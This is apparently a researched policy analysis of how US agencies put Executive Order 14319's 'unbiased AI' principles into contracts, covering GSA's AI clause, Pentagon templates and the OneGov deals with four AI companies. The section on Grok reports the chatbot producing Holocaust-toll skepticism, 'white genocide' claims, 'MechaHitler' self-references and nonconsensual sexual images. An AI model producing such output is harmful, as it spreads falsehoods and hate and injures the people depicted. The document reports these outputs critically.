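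Jessica Tillipman, who heads the government procurement law program at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" about the removal of the principles. She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that the changes show "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", but acknowledged that the executive order limits how far GSA can go. The evidence on testing supports her technical objection, but it is weaker support for dropping the requirement completely. The Department of Energy wrote neutrality into a contract, though nobody has yet shown that this promise can be enforced.

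EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, was less satisfied. She supports testing for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worries that officials could use the phrase to reject content they dislike. Anex-Ries also saw some room for political pressure, but thought the shorter clause left less room than the earlier drafts did.

GSA did not publicly explain why it cut the principles. A spokesperson told Will that the agency was using feedback to reduce duplicative burdens, clarify obligations and "improve commercial workability". GSA came closest to answering Tillipman's point with that last phrase.

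GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule through Refresh 34 on November 6, eight months after the first draft, but no public confirmation that it did so has been found. Even if the refresh went out on time, some companies already on the Schedule may not have accepted the new terms yet. GSA gave companies 60 days to accept the changes in Refresh 31, and the same period for Refresh 34 would end on January 5, 2027. Regardless of the refresh, the class deviation has been in effect since October 19, so contracting officers should be using the clause in new GSA contracts for LLMs.

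### Does the final clause satisfy the order?

The clause probably comes close enough to the order's truth-seeking principle. No developer can guarantee that a model will never state a falsehood, and the order allows for technical limitations, so "reasonable efforts" is a defensible standard.

Neutrality is harder to enforce. The order tells agencies to require that the model comply with both principles, but the final clause only gives the government a right to test for slant and request documents about it. The vendor does not promise that the model will be neutral. If an agency finds that its chatbot keeps volunteering opinions on immigration, it can suspend the chatbot the same day. But to terminate the contract for cause, it has to identify a duty that the vendor broke, and an opinion with no factual errors may not breach a duty to pursue accuracy.

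This weakens the executive order's financial penalty, because the vendor owes decommissioning costs only after a termination for cause. GSA also capped those costs at 25% of the affected purchase order. The executive order does not prohibit a cap, so GSA can argue that it filled in a detail Trump left open. If an agency places a $1 million order and spends $400,000 removing the model, the vendor pays at most $250,000 and the agency covers the rest. On a $1 order, the cap is 25 cents, which is effectively no penalty.

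The clause alone therefore looks insufficient on neutrality. An agency buying through GSA can fix this by adding its own terms, which OMB's memo already requires for each new LLM order. An agency that assumes the clause is enough would end up with a contract that does not meet the executive order's requirements. A correction would have to come from the agencies, the White House or GSA's planned rulemaking.

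### The Pentagon's templates

One day after GSA's softer clause took effect, the Defense Department issued a memo built on the full principles. John Tenaglia, who runs the Pentagon's contracting policy, told the military's buyers on October 20 that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, Harper reported. His memo came with three templates:

- a form on which the office that needs the LLM chooses how much disclosure to ask for
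- solicitation language listing the documents vendors must provide
- contract language for the statement of work, which sets out what the vendor has to deliver

Tenaglia described the templates as flexible, and the military services and defense agencies can adapt the wording to the context and risk of each purchase. The Pentagon therefore requires compliance without prescribing one uniform clause, which is roughly how OMB treated the agencies. Harper's report does not mention a channel for employees to report biased outputs.

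The memo came 223 days after the deadline, but the Pentagon had already addressed the subject. On January 9, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He gave the Pentagon's AI office 90 days, until April 9, to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for procurement, according to the text quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. The same article includes skepticism about what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends targets.

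Hegseth's order explained how to choose a model but did not supply contract terms or a way to report violations, so it would not have met the March requirements even if the AI office had finished on time. No earlier Pentagon procedure that met them has surfaced. Judging by the public record, the Pentagon was late, though it may have had unpublished internal instructions. Because national security systems are exempt, some of the military's most sensitive uses of AI never had a March deadline.

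As a result, a company selling the same chatbot across the government may have to make different promises about it to different agencies. Under Energy's clause, the company guarantees that the chatbot's default answers are neutral, while under GSA's it promises reasonable efforts at accuracy. At the Pentagon, the promise depends on how each buyer adapts the template.

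## How do the OneGov deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI relate to the order?

GSA's OneGov programme offers agencies discounted access to models from all four companies, and all the offers were open in early December 2026. None of GSA's 2025 announcements of the deals mentions Executive Order 14319. GSA keeps the details of the agreements behind a government login, so outsiders cannot tell from its public pages whether the companies promised to follow the Unbiased AI Principles. An agency that orders one of these models today must include the principles in its own order, whatever GSA negotiated.

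### Prices and dates

| Company and product | First announced | First offer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | August 6, 2025 | $1 per agency for one year | New deal, 50% off usage until December 31, 2028 |
| Anthropic, Claude | August 12, 2025 | $1 per agency for up to one year | New deal, 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google, Gemini | August 21, 2025 | $0.47 per agency, valid through 2026 | Same price, extended twice, now until February 28, 2027 |
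| xAI, Grok | September 25, 2025 | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | Same price, until March 2027 |

GSA's *Buy SI*, a page for federal buyers that GSA last updated on November 25, 2026, lists all four offers as current. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's new name for AI.)

OpenAI was the first to stop charging a nominal price. Under its new deal, announced on September 10, agencies pay for the tokens they use (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), with no minimum purchase. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user. The company said more than a million government employees already had ChatGPT under existing agreements. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved to the same kind of pricing on October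 27.

The table simplifies the end dates. The reseller Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* advertised the $1 Claude offer as running through August 10, 2026, and GSA listed August 13 as the last day for the ChatGPT offer, but both were still open in September. Anthropic then extended its offer from September 30 to October 31, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026).

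GSA had originally described Google's offer as valid through 2026, but the first extension ran only to November 15. The offer expired that Sunday, and GSA's website showed the new February end date on Tuesday (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Google declined to comment.

GSA's pages also give different prices for ChatGPT. GSA announced it at $1 per agency, but by May 2026 it listed the price as $1 per user. A department with 50,000 users would pay $1 under the first price and $50,000 under the second.

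The switch to paid usage could make the order's financial penalty large enough to matter to a company. If an agency orders $2 million of discounted ChatGPT usage and GSA's AI clause applies, the 25% cap on decommissioning costs comes to $500,000.

### What GSA and the companies said about the order

GSA came closest to invoking the order on August 5, 2025, 13 days after Trump signed it, when it added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's buying arm, said it was focused on models that prioritize "truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias". He didn't name the order, but he recognizably described it when he said this matched an administration policy that AI bought by the government "must prioritize truth and accuracy over ideological agendas".

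Gruenbaum did not say how GSA had checked the three models for bias. GSA officials said they had vetted the systems for performance and security, according to CDO Magazine's *US Adds OpenAI, Google, Anthropic to Approved Federal AI Vendor List* (2025).

GSA dropped this language when it announced the OneGov deals, starting the very next day:

- For OpenAI, GSA (2025) cited the White House's AI Action Plan and OMB's two April 2025 memos on using and buying AI, M-25-21 and M-25-22.
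- For Anthropic, GSA (2025) cited the same three documents.
- For Google, GSA (2025) cited the AI Action Plan and an April 2025 executive order on buying commercial products.
- For xAI, GSA (2025) cited only the AI Action Plan.

The plan links the deals to the order indirectly. FedScoop noted that the plan calls for contracts with developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". But GSA mostly cited the plan as a reason to adopt AI quickly, so the citation is weak evidence that anyone negotiated over neutrality.

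The companies didn't mention the order or neutrality either. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) promised strong guardrails and high transparency. Google's *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’* (Dahut, 2025) emphasized security and price. Anthropic's *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude* cited the company's safety testing and usage policies.

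This omission is understandable for 2025, because OMB had not yet explained what compliance meant. It is odder in GSA's 2026 announcement of OpenAI's new deal, which came nine months after M-26-04, the memo on unbiased AI, but again cited the two older memos and not that one. GSA's page for buyers also doesn't mention the principles, though it advises agencies on security, data protection and cost control.

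GSA's OneGov list in May 2026 included the phrase "truth-seeking" in its description of Perplexity, a search tool that cites its sources. GSA did not use the phrase for ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok.

### Which rules applied to which deal

M-26-04 covers every order that an agency issues after December 11, 2025, even if GSA made the deal before then.

If a department took the 42-cent Grok offer in October 2025, its order would count as an existing contract, which it should revise where practicable to include the Unbiased AI Principles. If it took the offer in February 2026, it had to include the principles from the start, even though GSA's deal with xAI had not changed.

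For the deals themselves, the dates work out as follows:

| Deal or extension | Date | After M-26-04? | After the GSA AI clause took effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deals with all four companies | August 6 to September 25, 2025 | No | No |
| OpenAI's new deal | September 10, 2026 | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's extension to October 31 | September 17, 2026 | Yes | No |
| Google's first extension | September 2026 | Yes | No |
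| Anthropic's new deal | October 27, 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's second extension | November 17, 2026 | Yes | Yes |

A deal marked "yes" in the last column may still lack the clause, because contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts. GSA sells most of these offers through resellers that may already hold Schedule contracts. If GSA recorded Anthropic's discount as a change to one of those contracts, the clause was optional.

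The new prices may have done more than the existing-contract rule to get the principles into agencies' contracts. Hickok had worried that this rule would leave the government's largest uses of AI untouched. But the $1 offers for ChatGPT and Claude have ended. Unless an agency amended its old order, it probably has to place a new one to keep using either model through OneGov, and new orders must include the principles.

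### Did GSA add the principles to the deals?

The information GSA publishes does not show how the deals relate to the order. It gives prices, end dates and short product descriptions, but only government users who log in can see the details of each agreement. CDO Magazine reported in August 2025 that GSA had not disclosed the contract terms for the three models it added to the Schedule.

The best public clue to how these deals relate to the order is GSA's announcement that OpenAI's new deal incorporates "GSA's AI terms and conditions" to help safeguard government data. GSA did not explain which terms it meant. It announced the deal 18 days before it released the final text of its AI clause, while the June draft, which still contained both principles, was circulating.

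If GSA used that draft, OpenAI may have promised more on neutrality than companies that sign the final clause. But GSA may have meant a separate set of data-protection terms, in which case OpenAI may have promised nothing on neutrality. The second reading fits the announcement slightly better, because GSA mentions only data.

GSA's general approach to OneGov also gives some reason for doubt. GSA tells companies that it wants to adopt commercial terms "wherever possible" and limit government-specific requirements to those that are truly essential. The standard terms it describes for OneGov agreements cover support, patching and access controls. A requirement to be ideologically neutral is highly specific to the government, though an executive order is a good reason to call it essential.

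### Does an extension count as exercising an option?

If Google's and Anthropic's extensions were options, OMB's rule for existing contracts told GSA to add the principles first, where practicable.

The extensions look more like new agreements than uses of existing options. In August 2026, Birgit Smeltzer, director of GSA's Office of IT Products, said some manufacturers had "already agreed to extend some limited-time offers", FedScoop reported. The government would not need a manufacturer's agreement to use an option it already held. Google's offer had also expired two days before the new date appeared on GSA's website, and an option normally has to be used before it expires, although GSA may have updated the site late.

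The contracts could contain options that the public cannot see, so none of this settles whether the extensions were options. If they were not, OMB's specific deadline did not apply to them, and GSA had only the general duty to add the terms where practicable. That duty still matters here, because a company that is negotiating a new end date can also negotiate a new clause.

### Anthropic's absence from GSA's list

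GSA's OneGov list did not include Anthropic on May 1, 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, but Claude was back on the list by September 17. Those dates do not show when GSA removed or restored the offer, or whether it formally suspended a contract. The dispute was over Anthropic's limits on military uses of Claude, not political slant or the Unbiased AI Principles. It was still in court when GSA agreed to the new Claude deal in October. Wilkinson said Anthropic's relations with officials elsewhere in the government appeared solid.

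### The complaints about Grok

Critics of the xAI deal argue that Grok violates the order's principles. More than 30 groups, including Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America, asked OMB on August 28, 2025 to keep Grok out of federal agencies. Axios (2025) noted that most of these groups object to many of Trump's policies, and that xAI did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

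The letter, published as Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok*, listed things Grok had produced:

- claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa
- skepticism about the Holocaust's death toll
- talking points that deny climate change
- references to itself as "MechaHitler"
- sexual images of people who had not consented

J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told FedScoop that the government's interest in Grok "smacks of hypocrisy". Senator Edward Markey had made a similar charge on the day Trump signed the order, citing a Grok response that said its developer trained it to appeal to the political right (*Markey says Trump's AI Action Plan and Executive Order are "factually baseless"*, 2025). That response is weak evidence, because chatbots' accounts of their own training are often unreliable.

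Senators put the complaint to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, at a hearing on September 10, 2025. When Senator Jacky Rosen described Grok's antisemitic answers, Kratsios said her examples "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate" and were the type of behavior the order was meant to avoid. When Senator Markey asked about Grok's conservative training, Kratsios said a model would violate the order if it wasn't truth-seeking or accurate. Rosen's office titled its account of the hearing *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit*.

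GSA announced the xAI deal 15 days later. FedScoop reported that the deal had been delayed following controversies at the company. The groups wrote again on October 29. In Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), they called Kratsios's answers an official acknowledgment that Grok's outputs violate the order. That overstates what he said, because he condemned the examples but did not say that Grok as a product failed the test. The groups also asked OMB whether anyone had evaluated Grok against the two principles. GSA's public pages do not show whether anyone has.

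The third letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (February 2, 2026), focused on sexualized images of women and children that Grok had been generating since December. Such images are a serious reason not to buy a product, but the order is a weak basis for objecting to them because its binding rules cover models that answer in natural language. M-25-21 gave the groups a stronger basis, since it requires agencies to stop using AI whose risks they cannot adequately reduce. The letter did not cite M-26-04, although that memo had been issued almost eight weeks earlier.

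Neither follow-up letter mentions a reply from OMB. Tech Policy Press reported that Kratsios said at a House hearing in January 2026 that he was not personally involved in buying Grok. He referred questions about the contract to GSA, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. X, the social network that hosts Grok, said the chatbot would no longer be able to produce nonconsensual explicit deepfakes.

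Lawmakers then questioned the Pentagon, which was also adopting Grok. In February, six Democratic senators asked Defense Secretary Hegseth about Grok's antisemitic content, according to *Grok Bot Usage By Defense Department Queried By Senate Democrats* (Clifford, 2026). In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) said GSA was among the agencies that had reportedly raised concerns about Grok. Warren objected mainly on security grounds, but if the reports are right, GSA had doubts about a product it was offering to every agency.

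These outputs are much stronger evidence that the deal broke the order's truth-seeking principle than that it broke the neutrality principle. Holocaust denial is false, and no exception in the order excuses it. On neutrality, Grok 4 did well in Anthropic's test of paired political prompts. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has described Grok as at times "too compliant to user prompts". If users asked for slanted answers, the order's exception for requested judgments might cover some of them.

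Timing also weakens the legal argument. The "MechaHitler" episode came two weeks before Trump signed the order, and it involved a public version of Grok that may run on different instructions from the version agencies buy. GSA signed with xAI in September 2025, before agencies had to put the principles into new contracts. The groups can still rely on the order's general rule that agencies buy only models developed according to the principles.

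The signers disagree about whether that rule is workable. EPIC, a privacy group that signed the first two letters, later joined the call for GSA to drop the "ill-defined" principles from its clause (EPIC 2026). EPIC can consistently ask the government to follow a rule it thinks is bad, but calling the principles ill-defined makes it harder to argue that Grok clearly fails them.

GSA was still offering Grok at 42 cents in late November 2026. When that offer ends in March 2027, any replacement will be the first Grok deal GSA negotiates with both M-26-04 and its own AI clause in force.
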